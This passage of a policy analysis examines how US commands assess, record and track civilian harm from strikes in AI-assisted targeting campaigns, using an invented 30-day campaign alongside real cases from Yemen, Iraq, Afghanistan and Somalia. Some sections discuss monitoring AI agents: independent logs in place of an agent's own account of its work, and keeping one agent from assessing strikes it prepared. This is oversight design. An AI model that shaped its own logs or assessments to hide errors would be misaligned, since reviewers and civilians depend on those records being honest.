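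Lewis and colleagues answer the broader fear that protecting civilians leaves a military "fighting with one hand tied behind its back". They reply that the approach weighs risks to civilians together with risks to the mission and the force, and that it can make operations more effective. That is a fair answer for policy as a whole, but whether a particular pause is worth the delay depends on how the pause is designed. In the invented day, a pause limited to files from one database delayed two or three strikes by no more than three hours, while a pause on everything would have delayed 25 strikes.

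The commander should also be able to lift a pause immediately by giving a short written reason, which can follow later in an emergency. To limit the effect of false reports, the cell could require a second source before it pauses strikes based on an outside claim. It should record how many pauses uncover a real problem. If only one in 50 does, the triggers are too sensitive, and officers will start to override them out of habit.

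Under the Instruction, combatant commanders "always retain the ultimate authority and accountability" for their operations. A short pause by the cell is consistent with that rule, because the cell would be using authority that the commander delegated and could revoke. The commander would still decide whether to strike, and would have more information when deciding.

Officers may also come to treat the cell's silence as approval. An officer who signs a doubtful file may assume the cell would have stopped it if anything were wrong, when the cell may never have looked at it. The command can reduce this risk by never asking the cell to clear a strike. The approval form should have no box for the cell to tick, and each officer who signs it should remain answerable for the file.

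## Assessing civilian harm after operations

Before and during a campaign, a command works mostly with predictions of civilian harm, and afterward it has to establish what happened. This is mainly the job of the assessment cell, which compares reports of harm with records of operations and assesses whether US forces were responsible. If the cell misses deaths, the command will also misjudge its casualty estimates and its tools, because it checks both against the cell's results.

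### From a report to a finding

Under Section 4 of Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, every unit working for a combatant command must report possible civilian casualties to the assessment cell as soon as practicable. Cells also take reports from aid organisations, journalists, allies, social media and the public. At this stage, the cell needs only the date, time and specific location, and some indication that civilians may have suffered harm and that US forces may have caused it. If any of this baseline information is missing, the cell should go back to the source where practicable.

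In the initial review that follows, the reviewer checks whether the report duplicates another, then searches operational data for any US operation that could have caused the harm. Witnesses can be wrong by a few hours or streets, so the search has to use "appropriately sized location and time windows". If nothing matches, the reviewer may recommend stopping there, and the commander or a designee decides.

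Matching a report of harm to a strike becomes harder as the number of strikes grows. Suppose the hypothetical command carries out 40 of its 200 daily strikes in one city of 100 square kilometres, spread evenly, and a resident reports that a blast killed two neighbours. A search within one kilometre over 24 hours would return about one strike. If the resident's account is so vague that the search must cover three kilometres and 48 hours, it would return about 23. The narrow search may exclude the strike that killed the neighbours, but a reviewer who widens it may never be able to tell which of the 23 was responsible. The reviewer could still conclude that a US strike killed them, but only after considering whether enemy or allied fire did.

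If the case goes forward, the cell or another unit carries out the full assessment. It has to consider all reasonably available information from inside and outside the government. Its report should list the sources, give the result and the lessons, and recommend an investigation if one seems necessary. The commander or a designee can approve the report, return it, give the work to another command, or order an investigation. Approval means the assessors did their work properly and the result fits the information in the file.

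The command must reopen an approved assessment if new information could change the result or if something else casts significant doubt on it. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) includes an example. Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on April 1, 2018, killed a woman and a child. After civil society organisations sent more information, the command re-examined the video with new methods, held more interviews and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The correction matters to his family, but it came too late to affect how the command fought in 2018.

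Damage to property is less likely than casualties to prompt an assessment. Commands must respond to information about casualties, but each combatant commander sets the criteria for assessing damage to civilian objects. The Instruction gives the example of damage to certain categories of protected places on the no-strike list. Under criteria like those, the invented command's strikes on three substations might never prompt an assessment, because the command hit all three deliberately and left the hospital building intact. Deaths in the wards might not count either, because the Department of War describes its assessments in its annual report as covering civilians killed or injured as a "direct result" of US operations. That may exclude a patient whose ventilator lost power.

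### The "more likely than not" standard

Assessors have to decide whether civilian harm "more likely than not" resulted from US operations, given the information available at the time. They can decide this without proof and without examining imagery. Under the Instruction, a case meets the standard if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and no greater reason to believe that they did not. Read literally, this wording allows evenly balanced evidence to meet the standard.

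Before the Instruction, the military was stricter about which reports of civilian casualties it accepted. Congress required an independent review of how the Pentagon handled civilian casualties, which RAND carried out with CNA. The review, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), found that the military's standard for accepting a report was "higher than advertised". Under the Instruction, issued the following year, staff are to stop calling reports "credible" or "non-credible" in public and use "more likely than not" instead.

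However, a standard that works for a single report can distort a total. Suppose the invented command receives 100 reports of one death each, and each report has a 40 per cent chance of being right. Every report falls short of the standard, so the official total is zero, although the best estimate is 40 deaths. If each report had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the command would record 100 deaths when the best estimate was 60. These errors cancel out only if the reports are evenly spread above and below the standard. In an air campaign where nobody can visit the sites, more of them will probably fall short.

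To produce a sound campaign total, a cell should record a probability for every report, including those it does not accept. McNerney and colleagues similarly recommended that the Pentagon use a range of estimates. The Instruction provides for upper and lower bounds, but only when assessors have already concluded that casualties more likely than not occurred.

An investigation is more extensive than an assessment. According to RAND, assessments show what happened, and investigations can show why. A commander can order an investigation instead of an assessment or in addition to one, usually because the case is complex or someone may have committed misconduct. If assessors find credible information about a possible violation of the law of war, they must report it. If the harm appears to result from a crime, they must suspend the assessment and notify criminal investigators.

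Investigations provide more detail, but they have not been much better at revealing cumulative effects. McNerney and colleagues found that the investigations varied widely in detail and that commands typically treated each one as an independent event. Some people involved in an incident never saw the investigation's results, so they could not learn from them.

### Four scales of assessment

The Instruction calls for assessments at "the most detailed scale practicable" and gives four examples of scale. The table applies these scales to the invented campaign.

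| Scale | Invented example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | The strike on the suspected drone warehouse | Who died there and which part of the target file was wrong | Other strikes that relied on the same faulty data |
| A connected set of operations | A night raid with 12 supporting strikes | Harm from the whole raid, even if nobody knows which bomb caused it | Damage that earlier strikes had already done to the area |
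| A sequence of operations in one area | 400 strikes in one district over 30 days | The failure of the water pumps after the strikes on days 3, 11 and 19 | Faults that affect every district, and harm beyond the district's boundary |
| A broader series over a longer time | All 6,000 strikes | A death toll well above the combined estimates | Which families lost someone, and where deaths were concentrated |

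The Pentagon's latest annual report includes an example of connected military actions being assessed together. In January 2018, US forces carried out a ground operation with air support at Al Baghdadi, Iraq. The department used witness interviews and site visits as well as intelligence and imagery, and assessed the operation as a single incident that killed eight civilians and injured 14.

The most detailed scale is not always the most informative, as the outdated population map shows. It puts expected deaths at 0.1 per strike instead of 0.15. About 90 per cent of strikes would kill nobody at the lower figure and about 86 per cent at the higher one, so the result of a single strike reveals almost nothing about which figure is right. In a district with 400 strikes, the estimates would add up to 40 deaths, while the true expectation would be 60. Chance would usually move a total of 40 by only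 six or so, so a gap of 20 would need an explanation.

Detailed assessment makes sense for accountability, because a family wants to know what happened to a particular person. But the Instruction describes assessment at a wider scale as a fallback for when detailed work is impracticable. To assess cumulative effects, a command needs the wider scales even when it has time to examine every incident. A commander could order both under the existing rules.

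### Assessment in large-scale combat

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, to study how civilian harm could be assessed in a large war. The study drew on case studies, existing literature and more than 25 expert interviews. According to the Department of War, the researchers concluded that large-scale combat may require assessments at the "macro-level" instead of the incident-by-incident assessments common in counterterrorism. They proposed that commanders choose a method based on how freely forces can operate in the area, the pace and scale of the violence, and the available data. The department expected to publish the study in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30.

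The study also recommends using the results in planning and targeting, analysing data with AI, and working with allies and non-governmental organisations to collect more data. The department's summary does not report how accurate the wider methods are, which matters if they are to replace work on individual incidents.

One possible method is to thoroughly examine a random sample of strikes, including strikes that nobody has reported as harmful. Suppose the invented command examines 300 of its 6,000 strikes and finds that they killed 45 civilians. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 900 deaths for the campaign. If deaths follow the simple Poisson model used so far, the true total would probably be between about 640 and 1,160. That whole range is above the 600 deaths predicted in the files, which would suggest that the prediction was too low.

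A command might use a broad estimate to avoid admitting to particular strikes, since a total of 900 deaths does not show who was killed or in which strike. The Instruction permits acknowledgment and help at community level where individual responses are impracticable, so a broad estimate could still be of some use to the people affected. But the command should keep every individual report on file and publicly listed as open, so that the sample adds to the work on incidents and is not used as an excuse to close them.

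Whatever the method, the people who will use it have to be in place early. During Operation Rough Rider, the US air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen from March to May 2025, the Center advised Central Command's assessment cell on how to judge whether local organisations were reliable sources. It also planned to send the cell reinforcements, but the operation ended after 53 days, before anyone could carry out the plan. The invented campaign lasts only 30 days, which leaves even less time to add staff once it has begun.

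### When the same tools prepare and assess a strike

The Instruction bars units and individuals directly involved in an event from assessing it, in both the initial review and the full assessment, but this rule does not cover the official who approves the result. The commander accountable for the strikes can also approve or return the assessments of them, personally or through a designee. The limited meaning of approval reduces the risk of bias, since an official who rejects a well-supported result cannot easily claim that it conflicts with the file. A command could reduce the risk further by choosing a designee who did not authorise the strikes under review.

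The annual report on 2025 is unclear about who assessed the strikes in Yemen. For each of three strikes that harmed civilians, the Department of War wrote that witness interviews and site visits "were not conducted by the involved unit" because the area was contested. The "involved unit" could mean the unit that assessed the strike or the one that carried it out. If it means the unit that carried out the strike, the independence rule would have barred that unit from assessing it.

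The rule also does not mention software, data or contractors, although any of these can carry a mistake from the strike into the assessment. For example, the invented command's database lists the clinic as a warehouse, and an agent prepares the strike from that entry. Two days later, a doctor reports that bombs hit a clinic, and a second agent searches the strike records for attacks on or near medical buildings. It finds none, because both the strike file and the map describe a warehouse, and recommends closing the case. A reviewer who had no part in the strike, as the rule requires, sees that two systems agree and signs the recommendation, so the assessment repeats the original error.

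Existing systems could allow the same AI agent to prepare a strike and assess the harm it caused. Maven's civilian layer can support targeting, and the Center has tested its AI assistant there too. Both facts make it technically easier for Central Command to use one agent for both tasks, though neither shows that it has done so. Using AI for assessment is still reasonable, given the number of records in a large campaign, as long as the assessment includes some information that the strike team did not use.

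The data for an assessment should include at least one source that played no part in preparing the strike. In the clinic example, this could be a dated photograph from the street, a health ministry list or a call to the doctor. As in red teaming, a different AI model would not help if it read the same database, and a person should see the original report before the software's summary. Using the same model with better data is safer, but the model may misread the new data in the same way as the old. The command should also test the software on past cases with known answers, including some where the strike file was wrong, and count how many cases of real harm it would have closed.

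A contractor that supplies targeting software has a commercial interest in the software appearing accurate, and it may also design the logs and search functions that assessors depend on. Assessors should therefore be able to export the raw records without the contractor's help, and someone outside the company should check that the records are complete.

Assessors should have access to the targeting system because it may hold the only record of the exact time, coordinates and weapon for each strike. They should use it to find out what the command did, and use other sources to find out what happened to civilians.

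### Evidence that official counts miss deaths

McNerney and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people for RAND's review, from military planners to staff of non-governmental organisations, and analysed assessment reports and strike data. They concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially when strikes hit buildings. They also found that officials had not consulted outside sources enough before rejecting reports as not credible. An earlier Joint Staff review, which they cite, found that outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

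Poor records made civilian harm harder to assess. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes an official who had to fly to another country to watch strike video after the military replaced the system that stored it.

RAND's separate study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, in Syria, addresses cumulative effects more directly. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read thousands of pages of after-action reports, casualty assessments and strike logs, according to *Civilian Casualties*, published by the group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently. Baldor reported that the US-led coalition initially acknowledged 38 incidents with 240 civilian casualties, including 178 deaths. Outside groups had identified 744 civilians (774 in Baldor's account) whose deaths they attributed to US strikes, and had reports of hundreds more.

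The study also estimated that the battle left 60 to 80 per cent of the city uninhabitable. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) quotes its conclusion that coalition forces "focused intently" on the risk of casualties in each strike but "largely ignored" the long-term effect on civilian livelihoods. Even a perfect count of the dead would not have captured this loss of homes and livelihoods.

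The strongest evidence from the ground comes from Iraq. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites between April 2016 and June 2017. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data. The coalition recorded civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017).

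The rate of one in five may not apply to the whole campaign. Khan and Gopal could study only places they could reach, and strikes in towns probably killed civilians more often than strikes in open country. But even if those places were unusual, the official process missed the civilian deaths found there. Khan told Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, that the journalists found 75 civilian deaths in a sample of 103 strikes and that the coalition had admitted none of them.

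Incomplete strike logs were part of the problem in assessing reports of civilian harm. An Air Force captain who assessed casualty reports told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed (*The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings*, 2018). They sent the coalition the coordinates of every place they visited and found that this was not always true. If a strike is missing from the log, a true report can look false, because the reviewer finds no strike nearby and recommends closing the case.

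All of this evidence predates the Instruction, so it cannot show whether the current procedure is as likely to miss deaths as earlier ones were. The 2025 figures are an early test, although the Pentagon was cutting its civilian protection staff that year.

### Four counts of the dead in Yemen

The Pentagon has assessed that its operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). All 153 died in three strikes in Yemen during Operation Rough Rider. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in that campaign (Middle East Eye, *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*, 2025). Smaller incidents account for almost all of the difference of at least 71 deaths.

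| Incident | Killed, Department of War | Killed, Airwars |
|---|---|---|
| Ras Isa port, April 17 | 80 | At least 84 |
| Saada detention centre, April 28 | 68 | 68 |
| All other incidents | 5 | At least 72 |
| Total | 153 | At least 224 |

The text of the Pentagon's report reverses the numbers of killed and injured for Saada, but its table and total both use 68 deaths.

Unfinished assessments may explain much of the gap. On February 1, 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen that non-governmental organisations had reported. Any deaths in those incidents count as zero until the command reaches a result. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* lists a strike on four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa on April 27 that reportedly killed at least 11 civilians, eight of them children. That strike is not among the Pentagon's three incidents, and the department has not identified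 the 15 under assessment.

The two organisations also use different evidence. Airwars collects local reports, social media posts and other public claims. It grades the reporting on an incident as "fair" when two or more credible sources describe the incident and a military force was known or likely to have acted nearby. Airwars does not have the US strike logs, so it can attribute a death to the wrong force. For example, most sources blamed the United States for an explosion in Sanaa on May 5 that injured at least 14 people, but one blamed a failed Houthi missile.

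The Pentagon used intelligence, imagery and public reports for its three assessments. In its annual report, it argues that it has planning data and intelligence that other organisations lack, and that outside information can be incomplete or inaccurate. This is a fair point about who carried out a strike, but it is less persuasive about who was inside a building, because survivors and neighbours often know that better.

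For a third count, the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights visited several strike sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives, first responders and other sources. Its study, Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), gives 208 killed and 341 injured in Operation Rough Rider. It also describes families that lost their breadwinner and people who lost farms, shops or workshops, effects that a casualty count leaves out. A fourth count, from the Yemen Data Project, is higher, with at least 238 deaths. The three outside counts may share some sources, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Still, Mwatana's interviews make it unlikely that the gap is mainly due to online rumour.

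Another possible difference is who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon excludes people it believes have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and the Pentagon counted none of them as civilians. The administration calls the victims "narcoterrorists", while some experts call the attacks murder.

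None of the counts establishes whether the strikes were lawful. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) argues that the attacks on Ras Isa and the detention centre should be investigated as possible war crimes. Such investigations would need evidence of what the commanders knew and intended, as well as a death toll.

A random sample can miss the few strikes that cause most of the deaths. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 US strikes in the Yemen campaign, and the two deadliest account for 97 per cent of the deaths in the Pentagon's count. A random sample of 5 per cent of the strikes would have had about a 90 per cent chance of missing both. A command that estimates a campaign's harm from a sample should therefore separately assess every strike reported to have killed many people.

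Undercounting can also hide faults in how a command prepares its strikes. The Pentagon's figure for Yemen is about 68 per cent of Airwars' figure. Suppose assessors in the invented campaign found the same share of deaths. The target files, based on the outdated population map, would predict 600 civilian deaths, 900 civilians would die, and the assessors would record about 615. The recorded deaths would nearly match the prediction, so comparing the two would make the map look accurate instead of revealing the error.

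A command could estimate how many deaths its assessors missed by comparing their list of victims with one that an outside group compiled separately. Suppose the assessors list 615 people, the outside group lists 500, and 342 names appear on both. The assessors have then found 342 of the group's 500, or about 68 per cent. If they found the same share of everyone who died, the total is 615 ÷ 0.684, or about 900. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. In war that is often untrue, because both lists tend to include victims of the deadliest and best-known strikes. The estimate would then usually be too low, but still closer to the truth than the assessors' count alone.

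## Recording operations and tracking harm across a campaign

Findings about one strike can prevent further harm only if staff connect them to the rest of the campaign. To do this, staff need comparable records of every operation, including those that apparently harmed nobody, and someone has to check the records regularly for patterns. Instruction 3000.17 provides for part of such a system. The Pentagon also planned a single database for these records, but stopped work on it in 2025 without delivering it.

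### What commands have to record

In the Instruction, the Department of Defense tells combatant commands to keep data, to the extent practicable, on the results of every initial review, assessment and investigation of civilian harm. The minimum for each case is:

- the date and location of the operation
- the type of operation, with details such as the munitions, the target and whether the targeting was deliberate or dynamic
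- the units that took part, and their aircraft, ships or other platforms
- whether civilian casualties more likely than not resulted, and how many people were killed and how many injured
- damage to civilian objects, where the assessment covered it
- lessons learned, and any action the commander ordered in response to recommendations.

The list omits the collateral damage estimate, so a command that kept only the minimum could not compare the deaths it expected with the deaths it later found. It also omits the software and data used to produce the target file. Commands also store results at the scale at which they assessed the harm. If a command assessed 400 strikes as one sequence, it might keep a single result that nobody could later break down by weapon or data source.

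A larger gap is that these requirements apply only to reviewed cases. Most of the invented command's 6,000 strikes would never be reviewed, because nobody would report harm from them. A separate paragraph directs commanders to archive data on attacks and other operations "to the greatest extent practicable", in time to support later assessments. That paragraph covers far more operations but does not list which data to keep.

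### Why strikes with no reported harm matter

Under Objective 6 of the Action Plan, the Department of Defense planned to collect operational data whether or not there was any sign that an operation had harmed civilians. According to the plan, assessors need this data because a report of harm may arrive years after the strike.

The data is just as important for finding causes. Suppose assessors in the invented campaign identify 30 strikes on wrong targets and discover that version B of a model prepared 24 of the files, while version A prepared six. Whether B is more error-prone depends on how many files each version prepared in total. If B prepared 4,800 of the 6,000 files and A prepared the rest, both versions were wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If each prepared 3,000, B was wrong 0.8 per cent of the time and A 0.2 per cent. An analyst who studied only the 30 bad strikes, which are identical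 in both cases, could not tell whether to replace the model.

### The data management platform

The Pentagon told the Army to build a data management platform for the whole department. The platform was to hold operational data, reports of harm, assessments and investigations, records of condolence payments, and lessons learned. Members of the public could have submitted information through it. Commands were to use it as their authoritative system during fiscal year 2025.

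By February 2025 the Army had finished three of five planned test releases, which could store data and take incident reports in a standard form, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). The Army planned the first operational use for October 1, 2025, but then stopped funding the project during wider cuts to civilian harm work.

Commands probably would not have had a good tool on that date. The inspector general's main finding describes the platform as on track, but an appendix reports that user testing had found it unusable, with significant problems in its interfaces and data handling. Perhaps the last two releases would have fixed these problems. The Joint Staff had also not told commands how to fit the platform into their reporting. Its reporting matrix covered first reports of incidents but did not specify which reviews and assessments commands should send afterward,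 or when.

The Instruction requires commands to use the platform "once operational", so because of the cancellation that duty never took effect. Commands must still keep the data, but each can use its own format. The platform was also meant to help the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence with three of the nine purposes that Congress gave the center by law.

The Department of War reports that the Center has begun looking for an interim solution among existing systems. The Center has also put guidance and training materials in an online library for staff, but the library, though useful, contains no running record of operations. A command could build a smaller tracker from its own targeting system, but it would depend on emails and meetings to learn that another command had already found a fault in a database they both use.

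### What agent workflows add

When agents prepare a file, the command needs to know which model and version did the work, which data sources it used, and the date of each entry it relied on. The record should also identify the parent task, which is the larger job that an agent's task came from. Suppose one agent splits "find drone stores in the northern district" into 80 searches and describes a drone store too broadly in all of them. All 80 files will contain the same mistake, but they will look unrelated if the parent task isn't recorded.

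Reviewers also need a record of the agent's actions, including the searches it ran and the reports it left out, and of who approved each step and how long they spent on it. Very short review times are more informative than long ones, because an officer may leave a file open during lunch, or do so on purpose if they know they are being timed.

Researchers have proposed ways to make such records reliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, argues for systems outside the agents that tie actions to a particular agent and its user. Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose credentials that identify who gave an agent its authority and what it may do. Both papers offer designs, mainly for civilian agents that use online services, and neither provides evidence that such records have reduced harm in targeting.

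Their basic idea still applies. The platform should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work may leave things out. Each file should have a serial number, so that a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. Comparing the number of transcripts created with the number searched might have revealed sooner what Anthropic overlooked in its first search for security incidents.

The next table shows two records from the invented campaign.

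| | Strike 1,412 | Strike 2,958 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | Day 8, northern district | Day 15, port district |
| Target in the file | Supply warehouse | Barracks |
| Assessment | A clinic; four civilians killed | A school; six civilians killed |
| Weapon | Guided bomb from an aircraft | Cruise missile from a ship |
| Cause that assessors gave | Analyst misread an image | Officer missed a note |
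| Model version | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Approval | Officer 12, after 11 minutes | Officer 31, after 9 minutes |
| Source for the building's use | National building database, entry ten years old | National building database, entry ten years old |

Each assessment gives a sensible explanation, and both may be right within their scope. The places, weapons, people and model versions all differ. The common source is visible only when someone compares the last row across the records, and that row is not part of the Instruction's minimum data.

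Both wrong targets relied on the database, which is reason enough to check a sample of its other entries against recent images, a task that would take a few hours. Two cases do not prove that the database is at fault. If 20 of each day's 200 files rely on it and it has nothing to do with the errors, the chance that two wrong targets would both rely on it is about 1 per cent, but an analyst who compares dozens of fields will sometimes find a coincidence that unlikely.

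### From counts to rates and groups

A count of reports can mislead when the pace of operations changes. Suppose the invented command normally carries out 200 strikes a day and receives ten reports of civilian harm, or five per 100 strikes. It then halves its pace to 100 strikes a day and receives eight reports. The count has fallen by a fifth, but the rate has risen to eight per 100 strikes, so the remaining strikes are more dangerous on average.

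*Civilian Battle Damage Assessment Ratios*, aimed partly at NATO's forces in Afghanistan, proposes that militaries monitor civilian casualties as ratios. It ties the ratios to reviews that forces already carry out, such as the British Army's battle damage assessments. This makes sense because a busy headquarters is more likely to add a figure to an existing report than to start a new one. The ratio should not replace the total, because a command that doubles its strikes at a constant rate of harm will kill twice as many civilians while its ratio stays the same.

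Staff can then group the cases by cause, place and source. A cluster of wrong targets suggests a problem with identification. If the targets were right but people nearby died unexpectedly, the error is more likely to be in the population map. Repeated deaths in one district might mean that displaced families have moved there, or only that residents still have working telephones and can report harm.

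Anyone who sorts the data in enough ways will find patterns that mean nothing. If a command tests 100 data sources and flags any result that would occur by chance 1 per cent of the time, it should expect about one false flag even if every source is sound. Staff should therefore treat a pattern as a lead and check whether it also appears in cases they did not use to find it.

### When ten reports a day become fourteen

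Staff also have to decide when a rise is large enough to act on. If the invented command's reports are independent and follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten a day, the chance of 14 or more in a day is about 14 per cent. An alarm set at 14 would therefore go off about four times in a 30-day campaign with nothing wrong, and staff would soon start ignoring it.

A five-day total of 70 or more also averages at least 14 a day, but the chance of one is only about 0.5 per cent. Over the six separate five-day periods in the campaign, the chance of at least one such total is about 3 per cent. Good and bad days tend to cancel out over a longer period, so a modest rise that lasts is much stronger evidence than one bad day.

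With fixed five-day periods, a rise may begin in the middle of one. A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, avoids this problem by keeping a running score. Each day, staff add the number of reports to the score and subtract a reference value, here 12, halfway between the normal ten and the 14 they want to detect. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They start a review when it reaches a limit, here ten.

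| Day | Reports | Reports minus 12 | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

In normal times the average day subtracts two from the score, which keeps it near zero. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real problem. The command should choose the limit by running the method on past data and change the reference value when the number of daily strikes changes.

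These figures are correct only if reports are independent of each other, and often they are not. One strike on a crowded house may lead to reports from a neighbour, a hospital and a journalist. If every incident in the invented case produced exactly two reports, the average could still be ten a day, but the chance of 14 or more reports in a day would rise from 14 per cent to about 24 per cent, and the chance of 70 or more in five days from 0.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. Staff should merge duplicate reports before they calculate anything. Some clustering will remain even then, because one faulty source can cause several incidents.

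Late reports do more damage. Suppose a fault raises the rate from ten reports a day to 14 starting on day 8. If reports arrive on the day of the harm, the five-day total would typically reach 70 on day 12. If each report takes ten days to arrive, the total would reach 70 on day 22, after another 2,000 strikes. Harm done after day 20 would not be reported until the campaign was over. The record would also show no harm for the first ten days, when the command was deciding whether its methods worked.

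The tracker should therefore store both the date of the harm and the date of the report. If past reports suggest that 40 per cent arrive within five days of the harm, and six have arrived for a given day by then, the command should expect about 15 in total. This correction is rough, especially if bombing has just cut the telephone network, but it is better than treating the six as complete. Evidence that does not depend on civilians' reports, such as the red team's checks of target files, could give an earlier warning.

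### NATO's tracking in Afghanistan

The best-known attempt to track harm across a campaign began in Afghanistan in 2008, when NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell. That August, an airstrike on the village of Azizabad killed many civilians. The US-led forces first reported no civilian deaths and then five, while UN investigators found evidence of about 90. A US investigation eventually settled on 33.

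The cell's first job was to check allegations, so that commanders would stop making statements they later had to withdraw. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, a small staff collected field reports in one place. By late 2009 they had enough data to look for trends. In 2011, ISAF expanded the cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team with more staff.

ISAF's share of civilian deaths fell from 39 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent by 2012, according to *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (2016) by Christopher Kolenda and Rachel Reid. A share can fall because the other side kills more people, but if ISAF had killed as many civilians in 2012 as in 2008, deaths from other causes would have had to rise more than sixfold. Total civilian deaths rose by only about 30 per cent between those years, according to UN figures, so ISAF was almost certainly killing fewer civilians.

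It is much harder to show that the tracking cell deserves the credit. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2009, restricted air attacks on residential areas that July, some months before the cell had enough data to analyse trends. Commanders also changed training and gave civilian protection more attention, and by 2012 Afghan forces were doing more of the fighting. Kolenda, who helped develop the reforms, names emphasis by leaders, training, and the analysis and feedback of data as the most important factors. His judgment is informed, but he has a stake in the answer and does not separate the effects of these factors.

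Shortland, Sari and Nader (2019), in *Recounting the Dead*, examined ISAF's changes more systematically, comparing six regional commands and several tactics between 2010 and 2013. Their data came from the tracking cell and its successor, so any change in units' willingness to report harm during those years would look like a change in the harm itself. Tracking also began before 2010, so the study cannot compare these years with a period without tracking.

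Tracking most likely helped by giving commanders evidence for restrictions that many soldiers disliked. Using ISAF's data, Luke Condra and colleagues estimated in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010) that avoiding a typical incident, with two civilian casualties, would mean about six fewer violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. A commander could use that figure to argue that restraint also protected the troops, though it does not measure how many lives the tracking saved.

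### The African Union's cell in Somalia

The African Union Mission in Somalia (AMISOM) fought the armed group al-Shabaab, at first mainly in the capital, Mogadishu. Most of the civilians AMISOM harmed were victims of indirect fire (artillery, mortars and similar weapons), according to ADF's *Efforts are Underway in Somalia and Elsewhere to Protect Civilians* (2015). Nobody tracked the harm at the time, so it is impossible to say how many people the mission killed.

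After criticism, AMISOM adopted a new policy on indirect fire and revised its rules of engagement. The UN Security Council added a Civilian Casualty Tracking, Analysis and Response Cell to the mission's mandate in 2012, but the cell did not begin work until June 2015 (Bijl 2022, *Civilian harm reporting mechanisms*). By then al-Shabaab had been out of the capital for almost four years. Any fall in deaths from shelling in Mogadishu before 2015 must have had other causes, such as the new policy or the end of the battle for the city.

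Later figures do not show what the cell achieved. *Amisom, Somali forces killed 92 civilians in last four months* (The EastAfrican, 2017) reports a UN count of 37 civilian deaths attributed to the mission in the last four months of 2016, more than a year after the cell opened. The United Nations (2017) attributed 4 per cent of civilian casualties to AMISOM in a report covering 2016 and much of 2017, and UNSOM, the UN's mission in Somalia, put the share at 2 per cent in another report. These shares are low, but they depend heavily on how many people al-Shabaab killed. Without a count from before 2015, nobody can tell whether 37 deaths in four months was an improvement.

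There is better evidence about why the cell struggled. Rupesinghe (2019), in *The Civilian Casualty Tracking Analysis and Response Cell*, found that AMISOM's division into sectors hindered information sharing, there was no fund to pay victims, and neither the mission nor the governments behind it had given the cell enough priority. The cell could therefore record a death without being able to compensate the family or change how a national contingent fought.

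Bijl compared AMISOM's reporting channels with those of US Africa Command and the Pentagon and judged AMISOM's the most advanced, since people could report harm by telephone or in person as well as online. But reports to all three rarely led to any follow-up, and the lack of a reply left some people angry. A mission that asks for reports and then ignores them may receive fewer, and its tracker would then show a drop in harm even if there had been none.

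The problem continued under the force that replaced AMISOM. That force recorded more than 70 cases of death, injury or property damage, according to Garowe Online's *Families*, and relatives were still asking the African Union for compensation as the troops began to leave.

### Getting from a finding to a change

ISAF had a clearer process for using data to make decisions. A working group reviewed incidents and sent recommendations to a board under the deputy commander, who had the authority to change how units fought. The mitigation team then checked whether units followed the new guidance. It also added lessons to the training troops received before deployment, as *Recounting the Dead* describes.

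US policy sets out most of such a route. Under the Instruction, commands must have processes to consider, approve and carry out lessons from assessments, and must send the Center the lessons and progress updates. The minimum data includes the action a commander ordered, but not whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked. The policy also sets no deadline for responding to a trend.

Suppose the invented command confirms that its building database is at fault. Within the hour, the review cell can suspend the tasks that use it. Correcting the entries may take days, and staff must also find the copies that agents have saved elsewhere. New guidance, such as a rule that every building needs an image less than 30 days old, takes longer to write and even longer to reach other commands. Changes to training would come too late for a 30-day campaign but would help the next one. The command needs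 all four measures because suspended tasks eventually resume and corrected data will become outdated.

A command also has to check that its remedy worked. If it tightens its rules in whichever district had the most reports of harm last week, that district will usually have fewer this week even if the new rules do nothing, since an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The command could get a fairer answer by comparing the district with similar ones where the rules stayed the same, or by rerunning the old target files with the corrected data and counting how many wrong targets disappear.

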